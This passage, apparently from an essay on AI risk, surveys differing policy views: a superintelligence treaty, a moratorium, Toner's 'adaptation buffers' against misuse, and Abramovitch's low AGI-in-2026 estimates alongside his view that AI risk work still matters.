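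The skeptic hasn't endorsed a particular policy either. The people who make this argument disagree about which policy to adopt. Colbourn wants a treaty banning superintelligence, and Ord favors a moratorium that would last until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. Four days after her essay on timelines, Toner published another in which she called nonproliferation the wrong approach to AI misuse. She would rather use "adaptation buffers," the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability, when it is still expensive, and when almost anyone can afford it.

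People can also support preparation without accepting the 10%. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Colbourn's post, put the chance of AGI in 2026 at no more than 10%, and the chance of disaster if it came at no more than 10%. He still considers AI risk one of the most important things to work on.
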